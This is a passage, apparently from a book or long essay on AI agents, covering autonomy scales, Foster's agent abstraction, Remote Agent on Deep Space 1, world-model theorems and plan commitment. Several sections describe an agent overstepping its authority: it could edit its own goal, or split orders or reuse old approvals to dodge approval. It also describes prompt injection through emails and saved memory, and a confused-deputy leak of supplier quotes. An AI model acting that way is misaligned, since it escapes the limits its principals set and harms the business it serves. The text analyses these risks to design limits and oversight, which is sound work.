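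In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people stories in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had asked for the hacking, participants blamed the user more than the AI, at 87 against 47 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, they blamed the AI more, at 74 against 50. The scores hardly changed when the AI had also chosen the goal of making money, so the choice of means seems to have mattered much more to these participants than the choice of goal. In a further experiment that added the developer to the story, participants also saw the developer as a major cause. These reactions to one fictional crime are evidence of how people assign blame, not of who deserves it.

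### Ability, authority and autonomy

The purchasing agent's ability is what its model, tools and access let it do. If its login works on every supplier's website, it can buy from all of them. Its authority is what its principal permits, which may be only purchases from three suppliers at approved prices. The agent could have authority to buy a part but be unable to because the supplier's website is down. Its autonomy is how far it works without someone directing or approving its steps.

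Foster treats authority as a relationship between agent and principal, so an engineer can't find it by inspecting the agent alone. The same program with the same login may have authority to spend $5,000 on Monday and none on Tuesday if the manager withdraws it overnight. Ordinary access controls can record that an account may send purchase orders, but usually not that it may do so only to fix a particular shortage.

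Autonomy is also separable from ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. This agent has more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. They conclude that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent without changing its capabilities or environment.

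An agent is dangerous when it is able to do far more than it has authority to do, and has enough autonomy that nobody notices when it oversteps. This can happen even if the program isn't malicious. In an old computer security problem called the confused deputy, a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a supplier might write to the purchasing agent to ask what competitors quoted. The agent has legitimate access to the quotes and to email, so it could send the supplier figures that the supplier has no right to see.

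### Who may change a goal, and what may change it

Foster lists several questions that programmers never had to ask about ordinary programs. One is who may create or modify a goal. In the factory, the procurement manager might be allowed to approve prices and the warehouse manager to change the safety stock, while suppliers can change neither. If the agent discovers that the safety stock is needlessly high, it would be reasonable to let it propose a lower figure. But if it could also save that figure, it could meet its goal by editing the goal.

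Delegation also raises the question of which limits a subgoal inherits. Suppose the purchasing agent has $5,000 to spend and delegates negotiations to three other agents. If each receives a copy of the spending limit, together they can spend $15,000. The budget therefore has to be divided, while a prohibition such as "no unapproved prices" should pass to all three unchanged. Foster lists authority, budget, constraints, deadlines, accountability and the right to revoke among the things delegation may need to preserve. Security engineers have long had ways to give a delegate only some of one's permissions, but Foster considers the general rules for agents an open problem. Revocation is easy to overlook. An agent's helpers can keep running after it stops, so one of them may still be negotiating a purchase after the original order is cancelled.

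Foster also asks whether an observation may alter a goal or only beliefs about how to achieve it. If an email reports that the price has risen to $4.40, the agent should update its belief about the price. If the supplier writes that the manager has already agreed, the agent should treat this as a claim to check, and its authority should not change. If the manager writes "buy nothing more from this supplier", the agent should change its goal. All three emails arrive as text in the same inbox, and the model interprets them with the same mechanism it uses to read its instructions. Foster calls this control-data ambiguity. Attackers exploit it through prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that an agent will read.

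Foster suggests separating channels that are allowed to shape goals from those that supply only information, and tracking how much untrusted text has influenced an action. The purchasing agent, for example, could accept approvals only through a system that checks the manager's identity. The tracking has to cover memory too, because a malicious sentence the agent saves today may redirect it weeks later.

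If an agent may drop any goal that seems pointless, anyone who can fake the evidence can make it abandon one. For example, a report that the factory has stopped making the machine that uses the bearings would seem to justify no longer stocking them, but the report could be false. The manager could instead write the condition into the goal, telling the agent to keep the bearings in stock as long as the machine is in production. The agent could then stop stocking them when production ends, without having the power to change its goal.

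Even good answers to these questions need enforcement. Foster defines a safety envelope as a set of acceptable states. An agent satisfies it if every state it could reach, under any policy it might generate, is in that set. Nobody can realistically check every policy a language model might generate, so Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits with ordinary code outside the model, such as code that blocks unapproved purchase orders, and keeping that code small enough for engineers to verify.

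### Scales of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, on a scale they adapted from self-driving cars. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, goal complexity is how intricate a goal it can pursue, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems as examples, all now old:

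| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Popa's two senses of autonomy fall under different columns. The autonomy column measures working without intervention, while an agent that can generate its own goals without bound scores 5 for goal complexity. Separating them seems useful, since a self-driving car can need very little help without choosing its own destination.

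Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a grid to score an agent's efficacy. They grade its impact as constrained (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3), and its environment as simulated (1), mediated by people (2) or physical (3). Each score equals the sum of the two grades minus one, except that an agent that can only observe always gets 0. A car with intermediate impact in the physical world therefore scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough guide that needs refinement, and it does need it for software agents. For example, an agent that pays a supplier directly fits none of the three environments well, because the money is real, no person passes it on, and no physical object moves.

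Feng and colleagues define their five levels by what is left for the user to do. The right-hand column applies them to stock ordering.

| Level | Role of the user | What the purchasing agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work | Drafts a request for quotes when the buyer wants one |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Contacts suppliers while the buyer negotiates, and hands over on request |
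| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences | Runs the purchase, but asks which suppliers the buyer trusts |
| 4 | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off important actions | Chooses a supplier and price, then asks for a yes or no |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and can switch the agent off | Buys without asking anyone |

The stock agent that waits for the manager's approval is at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question an agent asks. In Feng and colleagues' example, a research assistant at level 3 might ask what the user wants from a report, while one at level 4 picks a format and asks for confirmation.

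The role names can mislead readers who compare scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reproduces an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same words for the user, in the opposite order. Morris and colleagues also expect higher autonomy to become available as capabilities progress, while Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* adopts that distinction despite reproducing the older scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to grade the risk of agents that companies build in-house, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

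An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement until it succeeds often enough. The least involvement that works determines its level. This suits an agent that fails alone because it stops to wait for approval. But an incompetent agent that orders the wrong parts without consulting anyone would also need help to pass, so the test would give it a low level even though nothing in its design involves the user. The result therefore depends on capability, which the level was supposed to exclude.

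### How much autonomy people grant

Usage data, unlike the scales, show how much autonomy people choose to give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

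More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

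The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September and early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can finish the same unsupervised job sooner. The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

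Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions. Anthropic could not see everything that happened around each one, so a person may have later reviewed an action that looked autonomous.

By August 2026, Anthropic had begun to doubt that step-by-step approval offered much protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Refusals dropped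 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People working on their own projects might be more careful than testers with nothing to lose, but they would presumably also tire of reviewing requests.

In auto mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The check stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. The programmer Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% through. From mid-August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The agent now has more autonomy because fewer of its steps wait for a person, but the check still limits what it may do. Future surveys of how much autonomy people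 grant will be harder to interpret, because many users will not have chosen the setting themselves.

### Failing instead of working around a rule

A limit on an agent's authority matters most when it gets in the way of the agent's goal. Suppose the bearings will run out on Friday, the only supplier has raised the price, and the manager is on holiday. The agent could keep the factory running by reusing an old approval or by splitting the order into pieces small enough not to need approval.

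Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in draft on 14 September 2026, proposes a rule for such cases in the company's own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the draft a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview that appeared in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

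The reward function above gave an unapproved order a 100-point penalty, which a bad enough shortage could outweigh. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent instead discards every action it has no authority to take, then looks for the best of those that remain. If none of them gets the bearings by Friday, it reports that it has failed.

Waiting for approval will sometimes be expensive, because a stopped production line could cost far more than the difference in price. The manager might have readily approved the higher price, but the agent can't be sure of that. A company that wants orders to go through in emergencies can name a deputy to approve them. Recognising a workaround is harder. Splitting an order is normal when a supplier can't ship everything at once, and it evades the rule only when the purpose is to avoid approval. A model has to judge the difference from its own reasons for acting,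 in cases the rule doesn't list.

Nobody yet knows how well a model would do this under Microsoft's code. When the company published the draft, it had not used it in training. It intends a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

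## How an agent chooses what to do

An agent with a goal and a set of permitted actions still needs a way to choose its next action. A programmer can specify the choice in advance, or the system can compute it while running, and most designs combine the two.

### Four ways to order bearings

The simplest purchasing system follows a fixed rule, such as ordering 400 more bearings from the usual supplier whenever the total in stock and on order is below 400. The programmer has made every decision in advance, so the program will keep sending orders to that supplier even if the supplier goes out of business.

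A policy with adjustable parameters keeps the same form but changes its numbers. For example, a system might reorder when the count falls to this level:

reorder level = daily use × delivery time + safety stock

If the factory uses 10 bearings a day, delivery takes 21 days and the safety stock is 400, the reorder level is 10 × 21 + 400 = 610. When deliveries slow to 30 days, the system raises the level to 700 without anyone editing the program. But it can only order earlier; it can't switch to a faster supplier, because the formula doesn't include other suppliers.

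A planner searches an explicit model of what actions do. For purchasing, engineers might write this one:

| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Request a quote | A supplier sells the part | The agent has a quote |
| Ask for approval | The agent has a quote | The manager has approved the price |
| Place the order | The manager has approved the price | The part is on order |
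| Wait for delivery | The part is on order | The part is in stock |

The planner can work backward from the goal. Stock requires a delivery, which requires an order, which requires approval, which requires a quote. If the usual supplier has closed, the same search finds a plan that uses another one, although nobody wrote that plan. But the planner will never produce a plan to borrow spare bearings from a sister factory unless an engineer has added borrowing to the table.

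A language model in a loop doesn't need a table. Suppose it receives the goal, some tools and news by email that the supplier's plant has flooded. It may ask other suppliers for quotes, find an old message about the sister factory's spare bearings, and draft a request to borrow 200. It may also make a mistake, such as ordering bearings of the wrong size. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) suggests that such a model gets its knowledge from its training text, which contains many descriptions of events, actions and consequences. Learning to predict what someone did next gives the model practice at choosing actions, and learning to predict what happened afterwards gives it practice at foreseeing their effects.

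Foster places these four methods on a continuum from "fixed procedure" to "open-ended policy generator". Each step along it leaves more of the decision to be made when the system runs, rather than when engineers design it. Foster acknowledges that reinforcement learning is hard to place, because a trained policy may do things its designers never anticipated.

Foster's main distinction is between executing a policy and generating one. The reorder formula executes a policy that its developer chose, while the language model generates a course of action after it receives news of the flood. "Policy" here means a way of handling one particular task. In the broader sense of any mapping from histories to actions, the model and its harness already have a policy before anyone gives them a goal, and Foster grants that a trained model is a fixed function when it runs. Engineers can test the reorder formula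 before they deploy it, but the plan to borrow bearings doesn't exist until the plant floods, so they can only test the system that will generate it.

### Foster's case for a new abstraction

Foster argues that open-ended generation calls for a new organising abstraction, a concept around which computer scientists arrange their problems and tools. Existing examples are the file, which organises stored information, and the process, which is a running program. By managing programs as processes, the operating system can keep them apart, share the processor among them and stop one that takes too much memory, but it has no record of what any of them is for. Foster contrasts the process with the agent: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

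The purchasing agent could spend $200 on model fees to negotiate $5 off an order. An operating system can limit memory and running time, but those limits don't depend on what the order is worth. Foster proposes budgets that an agent would weigh against the value of its goal, and that would be enforced before the money runs out. An agent running low could then simplify its approach or ask for more, whereas a process that exceeds an operating system's limit usually fails.

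Foster identifies four properties of agentic systems. They are persistent, so an agent can use information it recorded a month earlier. They are autonomous, meaning they decide when to act, and goal-directed, meaning objectives shape their behaviour over time. They also operate in open environments, where they must interpret things whose effects no one has fully modelled in advance, such as an unfamiliar supplier's website. Older programs had some of these properties, but Foster considers it new for one general-purpose system to combine all four.

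The working definition has four parts, written (G, Π, M, E):

- G is the goal specification, which may be incomplete or change, such as keeping every part above its safety stock;
- Π is the policy generator, which determines courses of action at run time, and in the purchasing agent is mostly the language model;
- M is memory that lasts between interactions and influences later behaviour, such as a record of late deliveries;
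- E is the environment interface, meaning the actions available to the agent and the observations it can receive.

Foster presents this as a conceptual breakdown, not a formal model. For example, the breakdown doesn't specify how to represent a history or when a goal counts as satisfied. A language model that answers a single question is not an agent under the definition, because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one interaction to the next.

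One argument for a new abstraction is that the same failures occur in very different settings. Agents that manage cloud servers, run scientific instruments or handle purchases can all take damaging actions that people notice only afterwards, and Foster infers that the tools have structural gaps. A simpler explanation may be that most of these agents run on language models and share their weaknesses. Prompt injection, for instance, exploits how these models process text. Overspending fits Foster's explanation better, because any system that chooses its own actions could spend more than its goal is worth.

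### Kubernetes and the definition

Kubernetes is software for running programs across many servers. A Kubernetes operator works like a controller with a set point. If someone has asked for five copies of a web server and one crashes, the operator starts another.

The operator runs for months, acts unprompted and keeps restoring a target state. But its developer wrote the corrective steps beforehand, so by Foster's definition it has no policy generator and is not an agent. If the new copy crashes because a disk is full, and the developer wrote no step for that, the operator may keep starting more copies.

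In the broader sense of "agent", the operator counts as one about as much as a thermostat does. Foster's stricter definition helps engineers decide how to test a system, because they can inspect the operator's policy before deploying it. The definition is harder to apply to a system that makes its own plans from a model its engineers wrote.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999 an AI program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Operators usually control spacecraft with detailed lists of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals instead (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). Its mission profile held only two goals, to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

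The planner, one of Remote Agent's three main parts, began with an incomplete plan and filled it in using a model of the spacecraft. In the model, working out the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got from the navigation software a list of which asteroids to use and scheduled the pictures. The model also required the camera to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added a turn if the spacecraft was facing another way. When a choice led to a dead end, the planner went back and tried another.

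The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands, sending them and checking the results. For the executive, a goal was a state to maintain for a certain time. If the plan required a device to stay on for an hour and the device went off halfway through, the executive would turn it back on.

The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It tracked the commands going to the hardware and the readings coming back, then used a model of the hardware to find a combination of component states consistent with both. If the executive commanded a thruster valve to open but the readings showed no turn, for example, the valve might be stuck or a sensor might be wrong, and other readings might rule out one of these. Livingstone could identify some faults that no sensor measured directly, and it used the same model to find a repair.

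The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes how the software would respond if a camera stopped working. The executive would first request a quick fix from Livingstone, such as turning the camera off and on. If that failed, it would have the planner produce a new plan that still met the mission's goals. If the problem was too serious, the software would wait for help from Earth.

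*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports how Remote Agent's planner performed in flight. After the experiment began on 17 May, the planner's first search took a path the team had not seen in ground tests, because the file of target asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team also simulated a camera switch stuck on. When Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off and failed, the planner made a new plan that left it on.

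### The timing bug

About 20 hours into the experiment, the team realised that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the executive was stuck. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run.

The cause was a race condition, a bug that appears only when parts of a program run in a particular order. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the pattern in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One thread checks for new events, finds none, and prepares to sleep until one occurs. Just before it sleeps, another thread signals an event. The first thread does not check again, so it sleeps anyway and misses the signal. On Deep Space 1, a bug of this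 form left two threads each waiting for an event that only the other could provide.

The usual remedy is to put the check and the decision to sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads can't interrupt, so that no signal can arrive between them. The flight code lacked a critical section where it failed.

The bug hadn't shown up in more than 300 hours of system testing, yet Havelund and colleagues had found one with the same structure two years earlier, in another part of the executive. They used SPIN, a model checker, which examines every order in which the threads of a simplified program could run. They spent about 12 person-weeks simplifying the code for SPIN, and the checking took about a week. After the flight, they found the new bug with a related tool, without any contact with the team debugging it.

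Remote Agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives when it got stuck. As Nayak and colleagues report, the team wrote a fix, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the bug seemed unlikely to recur. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour run overnight, and on Friday Remote Agent met the remaining objectives despite another problem in supporting software.

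The bug was in the executive's ordinary code, not in a plan, so this failure doesn't show that run-time planning is dangerous. But the planner was also hard to test. The team had designed its automatic tests for turns of at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour. The tests also missed cases where an unlucky combination of three durations made the planner run out of time. Late in the project, the team used its knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 moments when the plan's shape would change, and tested 88 start times at or around them. These tests uncovered two more bugs, and the team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times.

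### Is this only planning?

Remote Agent fits Foster's slogan because it pursued goals by making plans that nobody had written. Foster at one point groups autonomous spacecraft with systems that follow predefined contingency branches, but later in the paper acknowledges that Remote Agent synthesised plans. It still isn't an agent by the full definition, because its policy generator relied on an explicit model that engineers had written for the task. The journalist McHale, citing Bernard, reports that it also could not learn.

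Foster argues that a classical planner's hard problem is to search within the formal description its engineers supply, while a language-model agent also has to work out what that description should be as it acts. Foster draws this distinction in reply to a possible objection that the agent is just another planner, and that computer scientists have known about planning for decades.

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a button marked "reserve" on a supplier's website. The button might hold the bearings for a day at no cost, or it might commit the company to buying them. An engineer would already have specified the button's effect in a planner's model. The language-model agent has to judge the effect from the page to decide whether it needs the manager's approval before clicking.

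This difference is real, but Foster's own continuum suggests that it is one of degree. Remote Agent's planner queried the navigation software for facts missing from its model, so even its description of the world was not complete in advance. The problem of testing a generator instead of a fixed policy also predates language models, since the Remote Agent team already had it. That team could read the planner's model to work out when its plans would change, whereas someone testing a language model has no such model to read. Foster's case for new ways of limiting and supervising agents is good even if "agent" names the far end of a familiar range and not a new kind of system.

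Foster notes that planners can also guarantee soundness, which means that any plan they return will achieve the goal if the planner's model is right. (The table above is wrong in at least one way, because it assumes that the manager always approves.) Plans from language models come with no such guarantee, and the agent may have done something irreversible by the time an error becomes apparent.

### A theorem about world models

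A language-model agent may have a model of the world even if engineers didn't write one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" that the world is its own best model, and that robots can behave intelligently by responding directly to what they sense. People who disagree can cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator must have a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same state. A policy that gave the same action in every state would meet this condition, though it would hardly be a model of the system.

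They prove a more informative result. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that helps a system understand it, predict it or make decisions.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, it is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change;
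- the agent can observe the whole state;
- the agent's policy is deterministic;
- the agent accepts goals made of steps in a set order, such as "reach state s, take action a, then reach state s′", and goals that offer a choice between several such sequences.

The number of steps in a goal's longest sequence is its depth. The agent must also be reasonably competent. For every goal ψ with a depth of at most n, it has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy:

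P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves ψ)

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and the failure rate δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 0.75 × 80% = 60% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

From such an agent's policy alone, it is possible to calculate an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

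|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.8, the agent handles goals up to depth 101, and δ is 0.2. The bound is then √(0.32 / 80), or about 0.063, and it falls to about 0.032 at depth 401. An agent that can handle long enough goals must therefore encode an accurate model, even if it fails often.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues find a probability by giving the agent a choice between two goals and observing its first action. Suppose someone doesn't know how reliable the supplier is and gives the purchasing agent this goal: "Press button A or button B, then place 10 separate orders. If you pressed A, at most k orders must arrive on time. If you pressed B, more than k orders must arrive on time."

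When k is small, B is the better bet, because a good supplier will easily deliver more than k orders on time. As k rises, the agent eventually switches to A. With a true probability of 0.8, the chances are:

| k | At most k on time (A) | More than k on time (B) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | B |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | B |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | A |

With 10 orders, a perfect agent switches at k = 8. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of orders, which gives an estimate of (8 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.75. With 100 orders, the agent would switch at k = 80 and the estimate would be 0.795. Each order adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so a goal with 10 orders has depth 21.

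A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two options' chances of success are close enough. If δ is 0.6, the agent may choose an option whose chance of success is at least 40% of the better one's. It could then switch at 7, 8 or 9, and the estimate would fall between 0.65 and 0.85. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

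The theorem is stated for an agent that is competent at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals. They are unusual goals, such as having at most eight deliveries arrive on time, which no manager would ask for. An agent could be excellent at ordinary purchasing but handle these goals badly, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing about it.

### The experiment

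Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with 10 agents for each amount of training, and then had them choose between goals of increasing depth.

With a maximum depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Agents at every level of training failed completely on some goals, so they did not satisfy the theorem's regret bound. The procedure still recovered good estimates, which suggests that agents may only need to be competent on average for it to work, at least in a small environment. For the most trained agents, raising the maximum depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031. Most of the remaining error probably came from what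 the agents had failed to learn.

But every agent in the experiment had an explicit world model, which it learned from its training steps and used to choose actions. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of whether an agent's choices reveal what its model contains. The experiment provides no evidence that an agent built without a model will acquire one, so that claim rests on the proof.

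### What the theorem leaves out

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no information about the size of any transition probability. A purchasing agent whose only goal is delivery tomorrow just has to pick the supplier most likely to deliver, so it makes the same choice whether two suppliers' chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

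The theorem also allows large gaps in an agent's knowledge of rare events. If a supplier has a 1% chance of going bankrupt, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.2 is about 1.6 percentage points. That is more than the probability itself, so the agent could satisfy every assumption while treating bankruptcy as impossible.

The agent also doesn't need to know what causes what within a single step. If late deliveries and price rises always appear in the same week, it can plan well in an unchanging market without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know more about causes to adapt when the market changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent that performs well across many interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

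Richens and colleagues left partly hidden environments as an open question. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these environments, and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that flipped a coin between A and B would achieve at least half the success of the best policy, so if δ were one half, its choices might reveal nothing. Below that threshold, an agent that chooses at random must still have a model, although the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough to recover the probabilities, so the agent can be less general.

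The extension to hidden environments is weaker than it sounds, because Cifuentes defines goals by the real state, not by what the agent observes. A purchasing agent's goal would be that the bearings have left the supplier's warehouse, whether or not the agent can find out. The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. With no time limit, such an agent can move at random until it reaches the right state, so it needs to know only which of the two goals is more likely to succeed. If the goals were about observations instead, even a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Real purchasing agents have deadlines and learn about distant warehouses from emails, so neither version of the theorem covers them well.

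*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) studies tasks that resemble bets on what will happen after an action. It proves that an agent that does well on these bets must have a memory that distinguishes between situations that call for different predictions. As in the 20-state experiment, the agent needs to do well only on average, but the result applies only to agents that face the right kind of bets.

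### Whether an agent can do without a model

An agent with a narrow job can do without a model. The fixed ordering rule contains no estimate of the supplier's reliability, but it may keep a factory stocked for years if conditions stay the same. Brooks was right that a system can behave sensibly without representing its surroundings. Where the theorem applies, however, an agent that handles many different multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

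Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in this model and that someone could extract it by observing enough choices. They don't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent might choose well through a huge collection of learned habits that together contain the same information. The researchers also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

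So a purchasing agent that runs on a language model may have much in common with Remote Agent, even though nobody wrote its model down. The engineers on Deep Space 1 could inspect their model for errors, but engineers who use a language model would have to infer its model from what it does. In the 20-state experiment, that meant estimating 2,000 probabilities. Nobody can list all the states of a real market for bearings, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable extraction methods to future work.

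## Keeping to a plan and giving it up

Once an agent has chosen a plan, it has to decide whether to keep to it as things change. The purchasing agent may choose a supplier on Monday, hear of a cheaper one on Wednesday and learn on Friday that the first has raised its price. It may never get the bearings if it starts over at every piece of news, and it may pay a price nobody approved if it ignores the news. Researchers studied this problem closely around 1990, and the problem has returned with language-model agents that run for weeks.

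### Why limited time calls for commitment

An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action afresh at every moment, but Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that real agents need time to think, and that the world may change while they do. If comparing all the suppliers takes an hour and at least one quote changes every half hour, an agent that insists on an up-to-date comparison will never order anything.

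Their answer draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, which treats an intention as a commitment that shapes later thinking. Once the purchasing agent intends to buy from a certain supplier, it has to work out how to get the price approved. It can ignore options that conflict with the purchase, such as spending the same money elsewhere. It can also plan on the assumption that the bearings will arrive, such as by reserving shelf space.

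Plans save time in this way only if they are stable, meaning that the agent doesn't constantly reconsider them. Bratman and his co-authors argue that plans should also be partial, because details settled far in advance often turn out wrong. In their example, someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but can still plan to buy the book, since a credit card would do.

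Philosophers disagree about whether intentions are a distinct kind of mental state or only combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the answer matters little for building agents, because intentions have a separate role in the program either way.

### When to think again

In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, a compatibility filter quickly checks each new option and removes any that conflict with the agent's existing plans. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets a conflicting option through if it meets one of a list of conditions, such as offering a very large saving. The agent should then weigh that option against its current plan, and may still decide to keep the plan.

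"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" illustrates the design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a terminal's blank display and brings a replacement picture tube. If it finds that someone has turned the contrast down, it should obviously reconsider. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, it may spend so long comparing repair with replacement that the small saving isn't worth it. If it finds a slightly different spare tube nearby, it may be right to ignore the spare even if it is a little better, because comparing the two would delay the next job.

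Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan for a conflicting option and bold when it does not. Either can be a mistake, and no override always avoids both. If an override let an option through only when thinking about it would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt every option that got through without thinking about it. The override has to take less work than deliberation, so it will sometimes be wrong. The designer can only choose which mistake to risk more often. If tubes are expensive, for example, Rosie should be quick to reconsider before using one.

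### One cycle of a belief-desire-intention program

Rao and Georgeff give a practical reason for storing each of the three components. A program needs stored beliefs because it can't observe its whole environment at once. It needs desires, a record of its objectives and their priorities, because these objectives may conflict, such as keeping shelves full and keeping spending low. It needs intentions to store its latest decision. Without them, it would have to decide again at every step or carry out the whole plan without checking whether it still made sense.

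Suppose the count of bearings drops to 380, below the safety stock of 400. One cycle of the program would go like this:

1. The option generator reads the new event and looks in the plan library for plans that a shortage triggers and whose conditions hold. It finds "buy from the usual supplier" and "transfer stock from the other warehouse".
2. The deliberator selects the purchase.
3. The program adds the purchase to its intentions. It stores each intention as a stack, with the overall plan at the bottom and the current subgoal, getting a quote, on top.
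4. It carries out one action, sending the request for a quote.
5. It collects any events that arrived in the meantime.
6. It drops desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

Then the cycle starts again. While the purchase waits for the supplier's reply, the program can suspend that stack and work on another. Because it takes only one action per cycle, it can detect changes between actions. This works only if each cycle is fast. Rao and Georgeff therefore rejected general logical reasoning, which could take unlimited time, and limited beliefs to simple facts about the present.

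### Three kinds of commitment

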